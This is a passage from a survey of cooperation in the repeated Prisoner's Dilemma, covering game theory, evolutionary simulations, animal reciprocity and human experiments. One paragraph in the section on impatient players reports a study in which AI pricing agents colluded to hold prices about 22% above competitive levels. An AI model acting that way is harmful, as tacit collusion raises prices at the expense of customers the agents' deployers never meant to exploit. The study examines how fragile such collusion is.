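All of this depends on there always being some chance of another round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect when they reach it, so both defect. In the second-to-last round, they know that both will defect next time whatever they do now, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and it predicts defection in every round, whether the game has 10 rounds or 10,000.

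A large temptation can end cooperation before it arrives. If both players know that one of them will face an irresistible opportunity to defect on a certain date, the other has no reason to cooperate just before it, and the same reasoning can then end cooperation in earlier rounds.

People often cooperate for much of such a game anyway. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to explain this while still assuming that players are rational and selfish. They supposed that one player, Column, thinks there is a small probability ε (δ in the paper) that the other, Row, can only play Tit for Tat, though Row is in fact rational.

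If Row ever makes a move that Tit for Tat would not make, Column learns that Row is not a Tit for Tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. So if many rounds remain, Row gains more by protecting its reputation and imitating Tit for Tat than by defecting once. Column does well to cooperate, because Row is either a genuine Tit for Tat player or acting like one. Column learns nothing about which type Row is until near the end, when too few rounds remain to justify the imitation and cooperation breaks down.

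Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the usual payoffs, Row is certain to imitate Tit for Tat while more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if ε is 10% and 602 if it is 1%. These limits are loose, so cooperation may break down much later. But in a game of 200 rounds, like those in Axelrod's first tournament, the proof does not guarantee any cooperation if ε is 1%.

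Even if Column knows that Row is rational, Row may not be sure that Column knows. Row then still imitates Tit for Tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because that is better for both. Cooperation can survive as long as Row's rationality is not common knowledge. It is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

In a second model, each player suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation and so prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. This comes closer to valued cooperation, and it can also sustain cooperation until the last few rounds. But both players must have this suspicion, because if it is common knowledge that one player has the ordinary payoffs, both defect throughout. Even with suspicion on both sides, permanent defection remains an equilibrium, so the players must also expect each other to cooperate.

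The most serious objection comes from Fudenberg and Maskin. They showed that a modeler can make a long finite game support essentially any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing which kind of odd player people suspect they might face, even when such players are extremely unlikely. In the Tit for Tat model, a small doubt about the other player defeats backward induction, and the result is cooperation because players suspect the other might be playing Tit for Tat.

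Players may also be uncertain about when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible again. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* found support for the reputation model in human experiments.

Cooperation is harder to sustain under evolution in finitely repeated games, because strategies that defect slightly earlier than their neighbours can keep spreading. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated this and found that partial cooperation could flourish for a long time before defectors eventually wiped out cooperation. Nachbar also argued that cooperation had looked so fit in Axelrod's simulation because restrictions on the available strategies removed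 the equilibrium of pure defection.

### Impatient players and hidden defections

A player who cares less about the future behaves as if the relationship were shorter. If a point next round is worth only 70% of a point now, a δ of 0.9 has the same effect as a δ of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is still above the grim trigger threshold but below the 2/3 needed against Tit for Tat. If a point next round is worth only half a point now, the figure drops to 0.45, and even grim trigger can't sustain cooperation.

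Even one impatient partner can weaken cooperation. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for rival sellers, who cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit reached prices 22% above the competitive level. This premium fell to 10% when one agent had a short horizon, and to about zero when both did.

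Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger but notices each defection with probability m, and never punishes by mistake. The expected loss from a defection shrinks in proportion to m, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + m(R − P)).

With the usual payoffs this is 1/(1 + m). It rises from 1/2 when the partner notices every defection to 2/3 when the partner notices half of them, and to about 0.91 when the partner notices one in ten. Missed defections also lower the value of G at which a single large defection pays. At δ = 0.99, a one-in-ten chance of getting caught lowers it from 198 to about 20.

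A longer relationship can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but it may not if monitoring gets worse at the same time. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general limit on how strong the incentives to cooperate can be, which depends on both the length of the relationship and the quality of monitoring. In the pricing experiment, Keppo and colleagues also gave one agent less access to its competitor's past prices than the other had, and prices ended up only 7% above the competitive level.

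Cooperation is even harder to sustain when an innocent partner can look guilty. Suppose two players agree that each may defect at random in 10% of rounds. A single defection then doesn't prove cheating, and grim trigger would soon destroy the relationship. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies players who run a statistical test on each other's record and punish only if the result is suspicious enough. If the players are patient, this can restore the full range of folk-theorem outcomes. The simpler version catches only a partner who cheats the same way every round. A version that tests fixed batches of rounds can handle any pattern of cheating, but it loses the overall guarantee against false punishment.

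Players may also disagree about whether someone defected. If each sees only a private signal of the other's action, a player who believes that the partner is cooperating should treat a bad signal as an error. Punishing the partner would then provoke needless retaliation, but never punishing would let the partner defect safely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that form an equilibrium at every level of patience above some threshold. When the players' signals are private and independent of each other, the only such equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection in every round.

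## Can a few mistakes or a few defectors bring cooperation down?

Even when both players see every move clearly, one may defect by accident. A player who deters cheating by threatening retaliation then retaliates against someone who never meant to cheat. The damage depends mostly on how the players respond afterwards.

### One mistake between two Tit for Tat players

Suppose Ann and Bob both play Tit for Tat and have been cooperating, until Ann defects once by mistake. In the next round, Bob copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Bob's cooperation. They then swap roles every round. With the usual payoffs, each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 each earns when both cooperate.

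The alternation continues until one player makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in every round until the next mistake. These two mistakes are equally likely, and any mistake during steady cooperation or steady defection starts the alternation again. In the long run the pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, for an average of 2.25 points. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the general formula as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is also the average for two players who toss a coin before every move.

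Rarer mistakes do not raise this average, because they lengthen all three phases equally. They help only if the relationship is likely to end before anything goes wrong. A long future deters deliberate cheating, but it also gives mistakes more time to do harm. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a pair makes its first mistake after about 50 rounds on average. Tit for Tat is then fine for a relationship of ten rounds but poor for one of a thousand, which is why a 1% error rate was enough to push it out of the top ten in the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament.

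### What forgiveness costs

One repair is to forgive some defections at random. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the field, gives the value that the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund recommended for very long games:

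q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]

Both terms limit how much a player can safely forgive. A partner who defects once gains T − R. If it then goes back to cooperating, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, and loses R − S if that happens. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain only if q is no higher than the first term, which is 1/3 with the usual payoffs. The second term, here 1/2, is the value of q at which a partner who always defects would earn as much as one who cooperates. The lower of the two limits applies, so a player can safely forgive at most one defection in three.

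If the game may end, retaliation is a weaker deterrent because it might never happen. At δ = 0.9, the limit on forgiveness falls to about 26%. At δ = 2/3, Tit for Tat only just deters cheating, so any forgiveness would make cheating worthwhile.

When two players each forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads to two more defections on average before cooperation resumes. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers faster. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. Suppose Ann and Bob both use it and Ann defects by mistake. She earns 5 and defects again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake.

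Both repairs make a player easier to exploit. The table shows average points per round in a very long game with rare mistakes, assuming Generous Tit for Tat forgives a third of defections.

| Strategy | With its own kind | Against a constant defector | What the defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
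| Unconditional cooperation | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift keeps switching back to cooperation, so the defector exploits it every second round. With the usual payoffs, the defector averages 3 per round, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players earns when they play each other, so the strategy barely deters defection. Brembs notes that constant defectors can no longer invade if the player returns to cooperation after mutual defection 99.5% of the time instead of always.

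In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund tested such strategies in 40 evolutionary simulations. According to Brembs, more than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift. But Imhof and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift corrects mistakes only when both players move at the same time. People exchanging favours usually take turns.

### Why no strategy is safe

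Mistakes damage particular relationships. A population can also lose cooperation gradually, without anyone making a mistake, because its members become too trusting.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, selection removes any small group playing something else. This is stricter than Axelrod's test for Tit for Tat, which required only that a newcomer do no better than the existing players. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that a pure strategy, one that makes no random choices, cannot pass the stricter test.

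Their argument, as Brembs explains it, adds two rare newcomers to a population of Tit for Tat players. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, cooperates with everyone already there and so earns exactly what they do. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. It and ordinary Tit for Tat alternate defections for the rest of the game, but Tit for Two Tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so both cooperate from then on. At δ = 0.9, Tit for Two Tats earns 27 points against Suspicious Tit for Tat, while Tit for Tat earns about 23.7. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, Tit for Two Tats spreads. Players who defect every other round can then exploit it, as the program Tester did in Axelrod's second tournament.

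The same trick works against other strategies because a strategy is a plan for every possible history, and most histories never happen. Where everyone cooperates, no one has occasion to retaliate, so selection cannot favour those who would. Brembs adds that Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that make random choices.

Mistakes can help here because they occasionally reveal these hidden differences. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that if every player sometimes errs, a pure strategy can be stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Tit for Tat fails this condition, since a Tit for Tat player who retaliates against another starts a feud that leaves both worse off. By contrast, Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1990 that win-stay, lose-shift is stable, in a sense that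 allows for errors, against all strategies of limited complexity.

### From reciprocity to unconditional kindness, and back to defection

The simplest way for cooperation to collapse involves only three strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that populations moved from constant defection to Tit for Tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and then back to defection. Once Tit for Tat has driven out the defectors, unconditional cooperators do just as well and can become common through chance alone, which biologists call drift. Defectors return once there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit.

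In a game without mistakes at δ = 0.9, a defector earns 14 points from a Tit for Tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else earns 30. Defectors therefore start to spread once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population. Making the game longer helps little, because this threshold rises only to 50% as δ approaches 1.

Mistakes speed up the decline of cooperation. In a very long game with occasional mistakes, Tit for Tat players average only 2.25 points a round with one another, while an unconditional cooperator among them earns nearly 3 because it never retaliates, so selection favours unconditional cooperation. Baek, Jeong and colleagues describe the sequence that follows in a population of 100 in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016). A single Tit for Tat player has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking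 over from defectors, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage. Once it has, unconditional cooperators easily replace Tit for Tat, and defectors quickly undermine them.

In their 2007 model, Imhof and colleagues calculated which strategies large populations play most of the time if players make mistakes and new strategies appear very rarely. Tit for Tat prevailed when the only alternative was constant defection. When they added unconditional cooperation, a kinder strategy than either, constant defection prevailed instead.

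Win-stay, lose-shift resists this drift because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a player using it defects by accident and the partner doesn't retaliate, the player earns 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators do badly and cannot become common. In the model, win-stay, lose-shift prevailed over both constant defection and unconditional cooperation if the benefit of help was more than three times its cost and selection was weak. When Tit for Tat was also available, a benefit of twice the cost was enough.

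García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain why a cleverer strategy does not end the cycle. If the relationship lasts long enough and players can use any strategy, every Nash equilibrium can be invaded indirectly. A harmless variant first spreads by drift, and a strategy that could not have invaded by itself can then do so. This applies to both defection and cooperation, so populations keep moving between the two. García and van Veelen conclude that the players' cognitive sophistication may matter less than how new strategies arise.

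In simulations, cooperation can rise and fall irregularly. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's runs, players defected almost constantly until about generation 92,000, when a strategy close to Tit for Tat invaded. Generous Tit for Tat replaced it, still more forgiving strategies drifted in, and a version of grim trigger took over. Tit for Tat then invaded again and gave way to win-stay, lose-shift, which lasted until the run ended at generation ten million. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found that the overall level of cooperation can even vary chaotically. Axelrod had argued that cooperation does not fall back once it has started to rise, but under these conditions it can.

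### How reciprocators get back in

Cooperation can also recover, because constant defection is vulnerable to small clusters of reciprocators. At δ = 0.9 Tit for Tat players can invade a population of defectors if about 5% of their meetings are with one another. In general, that share has to exceed

(1 − δ)(P − S)/(R − δP − (1 − δ)S).

With the usual payoffs, this is 20% at δ = 0.5 and 0.5% at δ = 0.99. A long future therefore makes it much easier for cooperation to start, but does little to stop reciprocators from becoming too trusting later.

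Tit for Tat is good at invading a population of defectors because a defector can exploit it only once. In the very long game of the table above, it can invade if any share of its meetings, however small, is with its own kind. Generous Tit for Tat needs a share of about 14%; win-stay, lose-shift needs 20%; and unconditional cooperation needs 33%. But the strictness that protects Tit for Tat from defectors also makes it a poor partner for itself once mistakes occur. This explains why it can help win-stay, lose-shift establish itself without becoming common in the long run.

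These figures assume that defectors stay with the same partner. Brembs describes a model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar in which defectors leave as soon as a partner stops cooperating and look for another victim. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, cooperation is never stable if a defector can find a new partner within one round. If the search takes very long, cooperation is stable only if partnerships last more than two rounds on average. A few mobile defectors can therefore do more damage than a larger number who have to stay with the partners they cheated.

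### Large populations and small ones

The models that predict collapse usually assume small populations, very rare new strategies, or both. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, ran simulations without either assumption. In each generation, players play very long games with random partners. Each player then either adopts a random new strategy, with a probability called the mutation rate, or compares its earnings with another player's and probably copies that player's strategy if it earned more.

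When helpers gave up about 95% of what the receiver gained, the median cooperation rate was 54% in a population of 100, 97% in a population of 1,000 and 99% in a population of 10,000. When they gave up 99%, cooperation failed entirely in populations below about 2,500 but reached about 91% at 100,000. At 99.8%, where there is very little to gain from cooperating, almost no cooperation survived.

The mutation rate also had to be fairly high. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated more than 90% of the time when the rate was between about 0.03% and 4%. At much lower rates, it often got stuck in defection until reciprocators appeared. At higher rates, random newcomers arrived faster than selection could remove them.

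In the Prisoner's Dilemma, strategies that respond only to the previous round were enough to reach nearly full cooperation. In Snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, players had to remember two rounds to do as well in every game. Taking turns works best in many of these games, but populations with a one-round memory tended to settle into a less profitable pattern.

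Cooperation still collapses in small populations because reciprocators gradually become more lenient. With 100 players, raising the mutation rate only shortened the periods of cooperation. With 1,000 players, a moderate rate made these periods about two and a half times as long as when new strategies were very rare, up to roughly 50,000 generations. Nowak attributes this to a diverse mix of strategies slowing the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Presumably, the continued presence of defectors gives retaliators an advantage over unconditional cooperators. If so, a few defectors can protect cooperation in a large population, as long as they never disappear.

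The result is an important correction to the pessimistic models, but it depends on several favourable conditions. Cooperation fell in some games when the minimum error rate reached about 1%, most of all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games were either endless or lasted 1,000 rounds on average. In many games, payoffs stayed low unless new strategies tended towards extremes, such as almost always cooperating after a given outcome. A population of thousands is also a poor model for a few firms or states that deal mainly with one another.

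Longer memory may help small groups keep cooperating. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), Murase and Baek searched strategies based on the previous three rounds. They found a few, including CAPRI, that selection does not replace in a population of any size, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. Their proof applies to games in which future payoffs count as much as present ones.

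### Extortion

A defector can also exploit a partner more subtly, by cooperating just often enough to make it worthwhile for the partner to keep cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this reliably. They discovered a class of "zero-determinant" strategies, named after the algebra behind them, which let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate strategy of this kind enforces

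(own score − P) = χ × (partner's score − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

With the usual payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner in Press and Dyson's example cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and never after mutual defection. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner still defects in about 36% of rounds and averages 3.73 points to the partner's 1.91. The partner could punish this by defecting, but it would lose points too, and if it always defected, both would soon be earning 1. A partner that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score therefore ends up cooperating fully, and remembering more past rounds does not help it escape the extortion.

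Tit for Tat is the limiting case in which the extortion factor χ is 1 and both players get the same score. A higher χ raises the extortioner's score towards a limit of 4⅓ points, but it also pushes the partner's score down towards 1, until the partner has almost no reason to cooperate.

Resistance can make sense if the extortioner might change its strategy in response, because a partner who accepts a loss now may get better terms later. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy, resistance achieves nothing.

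Extortion works badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each tries to earn a surplus above P several times the other's. Both can succeed only if both surpluses are zero, so they earn 1 point each. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners could help a population escape from constant defection but did not last, except in very small populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a neighbour can matter more than scoring well. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze also found zero-determinant strategies to be unstable, except that such a strategy can be stable if its players recognize their own kind, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else.

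The strategies that last tend to be generous. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who earn the full reward when both cooperate but bear more than half the loss when cooperation fails. In all but the smallest populations, selection favoured these players over extortioners. But in a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement only if its own loss is no more than about twice its partner's. Generosity may not be permanent, though. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, again found a cycle in which extortioners help a selfish population become generous, but other strategies can then undermine the generous ones.

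All of this assumes that extortioners eventually have to deal with one another. When two separate populations interact, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, an extortioner never meets members of its own population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated this case and found that the population that adapted more slowly gained more. The faster population kept adjusting to the other and eventually cooperated, while the slower one kept making the same demands. In one simulation, the hosts got more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

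## Do animals and people keep cooperating when they could gain by cheating?

Unlike a modeller, who chooses the payoffs and sees every defection, a biologist watching wild animals rarely knows how much a favour harmed the giver or helped the recipient, and may wait years to see whether the recipient returns it. Two animals may also help each other because they are relatives, or just because they spend a lot of time together. The most convincing test is to stop one partner from helping and see whether the other then stops too, but few studies have managed this.

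### Favours returned over years

Some of the best field evidence comes from superb starlings, African birds that live in groups of 7 to 60. Each group has up to seven breeding pairs, and other members help them by feeding the chicks and guarding the nest. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) analyses 20 years of observations from Kenya, covering 40 breeding seasons and 410 nests.

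The starlings favoured relatives, giving 76% more help at a relatedness of 0.19, somewhat closer than full cousins, than at zero. But more than half of the help from birds that had stayed in the group where they hatched went to non-relatives. Even on days when a helper could have gone to a relative's nest, it had about a 39% chance of helping at a non-relative's.

Starlings can repay one another because they switch between breeding and helping, often several times in a lifetime. Earl and colleagues identified 528 pairs in which they could have observed a bird helping a breeder and later receiving help from it. They observed this in 142 pairs (27%), some related and some not. The return help came an average of 272 days later. About half of these pairs were of the same sex, so courtship can't be the whole explanation.

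The 27% is probably too low, because the observers saw most pairs together on only one day and must have missed many favours. The amount of help is more informative. After allowing for kinship, birds in reciprocating pairs helped each other at 2.7 times the rate of birds in other pairs. Help from a particular partner also predicted a bird's behaviour better than the total help it received from the group. The pattern came mainly from birds that had joined from other groups. Females that stayed where they hatched never bred there, so nobody could repay them in kind.

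Three breeding seasons of data were enough to detect the starlings' favouritism towards relatives, but detecting reciprocity took at least 27. A researcher who stopped after ten years would have concluded that the starlings helped kin but did not reciprocate.

However, Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if help had gone in both directions at any time, and they did not test whether a bird would stop helping a partner that was prevented from repaying. Helpers may also benefit simply because the birds they help survive and keep the group large, since starlings in larger groups live longer. Biologists use the term pseudo-reciprocity for cases like this, where an animal helps another because it benefits from what the other does in its own interest. Earl and colleagues think both processes probably occur.

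Vampire bats live on blood, and on a given night a bat usually gets either a large meal or nothing. A bat that has fed can regurgitate some blood for one that has not. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate. This study became the textbook case of reciprocity in animals, although it included very few feedings between non-relatives. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, report that 70% of the study's 110 observed feedings were mothers feeding their pups. The observers knew how the bats were related in 21 of the other feedings, and only one of those was between non-relatives.

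In *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) kept one captive bat at a time from feeding for a night, returned it to the group and recorded which bats fed it. They recorded 204 donations over two years in a group of relatives and non-relatives. The amount of food one bat gave another depended on how much it got back from that bat, and kinship made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for this and other factors. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats had ignored kinship.

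The bats were not playing Tit for Tat, however. The correlation between a donation and the most recent one in the other direction was only 0.28, and a hungry bat typically got food from about four others. Giving and receiving evened out only over longer periods.

These partnerships also form slowly. Five bats caught at different sites in Trinidad groomed one another more over several weeks together, but none fed another. In a later experiment, strangers lived together for 15 months, and food sharing began in 14.5% of the 608 possible pairs, usually after grooming had increased. A bat risks little by grooming a new partner, so it can learn how the partner behaves before giving it food.

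Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, tested what bats gain by feeding non-relatives. They withheld food from each of 14 females in turn, and for part of the experiment they also stopped her past donors from feeding her, by removing them or fasting them too. Females that had fed non-relatives got more food from outside their family when they needed it. Feeding non-relatives therefore works a bit like insurance against losing a close relative. This is a benefit of reciprocity, but it is not evidence that bats drop partners who fail to repay, which Carter and Wilkinson had said in 2013 still needed to be tested.

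Bats may also have other reasons to keep a partner alive. Ripperger and Carter (2021) fitted 50 females with proximity sensors and found that close partners left the roost separately but often met up again while hunting (*Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*).

### Controlling what the partner does

Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, put two unrelated female rats side by side with wire mesh between them. One could pull a stick that moved an oat flake within the other's reach, but got nothing for doing so. The experimenters gave each of 14 rats seven minutes with a partner that pulled for it and, in a separate session, seven minutes with one that did not. After each session, they swapped the roles.

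The rats pulled more often for the partner that had fed them. The experimenters also made the tray harder to pull, in steps from 1 to 5 newtons, and taught the rats a visual sign for each level. As pulling got harder, the rats helped both partners less, but their help for the unhelpful partner fell faster. They also took longer to start helping that partner, so they seem to have considered the effort before touching the stick.

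Receiving food might itself make a rat more inclined to pull sticks, so the experimenters gave both rats food after the first session, whether or not the partner had helped. Earlier work with the same apparatus had found that rats left alone pulled equally often whichever partner they had just met.

Alternatively, rats may become more helpful after being helped, regardless of who helped them. *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (2007) describes an experiment in which help from anonymous rats had this effect. Such generalised reciprocity would protect a cooperator much less well than direct reciprocity, because a cheat can receive help prompted by the cooperation of others. Schweinfurth (2020), in *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, concludes that females show generalised reciprocity but males do not, and that rats also use direct reciprocity when they meet the same partner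 repeatedly.

Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024), in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, tested whether a rat helped by a partner in one task would favour that partner in another. They confined a rat in a tube. One partner opened the door, and the two could then pull in food together. Another partner could not open the door because the experimenters had locked it, but could get food for itself. When the rat later met both partners at once, it made 48% more joint pulls with the one that had freed it.

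In a separate test, the rats showed no preference for sisters over unrelated cage mates, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of a third in either direction. In the main experiment, joint pulls fed both rats immediately, so the results show whom a rat prefers to work with, not whether it would resist a chance to cheat.

Schweinfurth notes that critics object to the artificial apparatus and the long training. She replies that rats reciprocate grooming without any training, and will also trade it for food. Some evidence also comes from wild dwarf mongooses. Earl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played recorded calls to make certain individuals seem to keep watch more than they really did. Other group members groomed those individuals more later that day.

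### How much of this is reciprocity?

Sceptics such as Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, count an exchange as reciprocity only if each animal could benefit immediately by cheating and the partners deter cheating by withholding help from cheats. They point out that Trivers's own non-human examples, cleaner fish and warning calls, do not meet this standard. They also cite an earlier review of animal societies, which concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity was rare and that mutual benefit, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion mattered more.

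Experiments that give animals the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma have mostly found little evidence that they keep cooperating when defection pays. Rats often end up defecting. In one set of experiments they cooperated with each other in almost half of the rounds, but their sequence of moves did not fit Tit for Tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Blue jays did not learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they did when experimenters changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did. The claim that sticklebacks play Tit for Tat when they approach a predator in pairs is disputed, because it isn't clear that the fish face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leimar and McNamara allow that some form of reciprocity may be one of several reasons vampire bats share food.

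Earl and colleagues reply that Tit for Tat led biologists to look for too narrow a form of reciprocity. Animals with long relationships can gradually shift from less helpful partners to more helpful ones, which doesn't require detailed tracking of favors and is hard to detect in the field. They also object to treating each rival explanation as evidence against reciprocity, since reciprocity probably evolved from help that already benefited the helper for some other reason.

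Much of this disagreement is about what counts as reciprocity. The sceptics' definition is the useful one for testing whether animals keep cooperating when they could cheat, because it requires that they have the chance to cheat. The starling and bat studies are promising but haven't been shown to meet that definition. The rat experiments come closer because pulling takes effort and brings no immediate reward, though only a few oat flakes are at stake.

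One of the best cases is a small sea worm, *Ophryotrocha diadema*. Each worm is both male and female, and partners take turns laying eggs for the other to fertilise. A clutch can use up 38% of a worm's bodily resources, while sperm use almost none, so a worm could gain by fertilising its partner's eggs and never laying any. In *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence*, Lorenzi, Schleicherová and colleagues (2021) found that worms were cautious when laying first, producing clutches about half the size of those laid by worms responding to a partner's eggs. Large worms also began laying after 2.9 days with a large partner but after 4.5 days with a small one, which had fewer eggs to offer in return.

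The partner's size mattered, which it should not have if laying eggs mainly benefited the worm that laid them. Worms also gave more eggs to partners that gave them more, which would remain unexplained even if large worms were better mates.

Isolated pairs of these worms reliably trade eggs. But when several partners are available, established pairs may split up, and some worms stop laying eggs and act only as males for weeks or even for life. The theory of repeated games predicts this when a defector can easily find another partner.

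Cleaner fish also cheat when they can. They eat parasites off larger fish but prefer to bite off skin mucus. Leimar and McNamara describe how the larger fish respond by leaving or chasing the cleaner. In both species, cooperation is common but depends on what the partner can do about cheating.

### People in open-ended games

Experiments on people can measure the temptation to cheat precisely, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and pays participants in cash. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people cooperate more when another round is more likely only because the game lasts longer. When the chance of another round (δ) is 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, so some participants instead played games that they knew would last exactly four rounds. About a third of them cooperated in the first round and only about a tenth in the last.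 Cooperation held up much better in the games with no fixed end, so people were responding to the chance of future rounds and not just to the number of rounds.

Experience strengthens this effect. When δ is too low to support cooperation, people gradually learn to defect. When it is well above the threshold, they often learn to cooperate, though many still did not in the pooled data of Dal Bó and Fréchette. In their 2018 survey of these experiments, most players were best described by one of three strategies: permanent defection, grim trigger or Tit for Tat. So most of those who cooperated did so conditionally.

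People who keep cooperating may value cooperation, or they may only be calculating that they will gain from it. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) compared people's play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their behaviour in a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give to another. People who gave more in the dictator game cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but generosity made no clear difference when it could. They concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly because it earns them more in the long run, so most laboratory cooperation is probably strategic.

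### What people do near a known ending

When people know which round is the last, they usually cooperate for a while and stop near the end, although backward induction predicts defection throughout. Researchers long disagreed about whether experience brings people closer to that prediction. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) presents a reanalysis of earlier experiments and new ones with games of four and eight rounds.

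In experiments on repeated games with a known last round, players learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, as long as their partner had not defected first. With experience, they began defecting earlier. This is the unravelling that backward induction describes, but it was slow, and in some versions of the game a lot of cooperation remained when the experiment ended. Average cooperation can even rise at first, because beginners are still learning that cooperating early in the game benefits them, so the average alone can hide the shift towards earlier defection.

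A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which is too short to show whether players keep defecting earlier as they gain experience. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play online for 20 consecutive weekdays. Each person played up to 400 games of ten rounds. The first defection came in progressively earlier rounds for about a week, and then its timing stabilized.

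The reason was that about 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", as Mao and colleagues called them. They kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though they had plenty of time to learn that defecting first would earn them more. Their cooperation was still conditional, because they retaliated. But they passed up a profitable defection in game after game, as we would expect if they valued cooperation.

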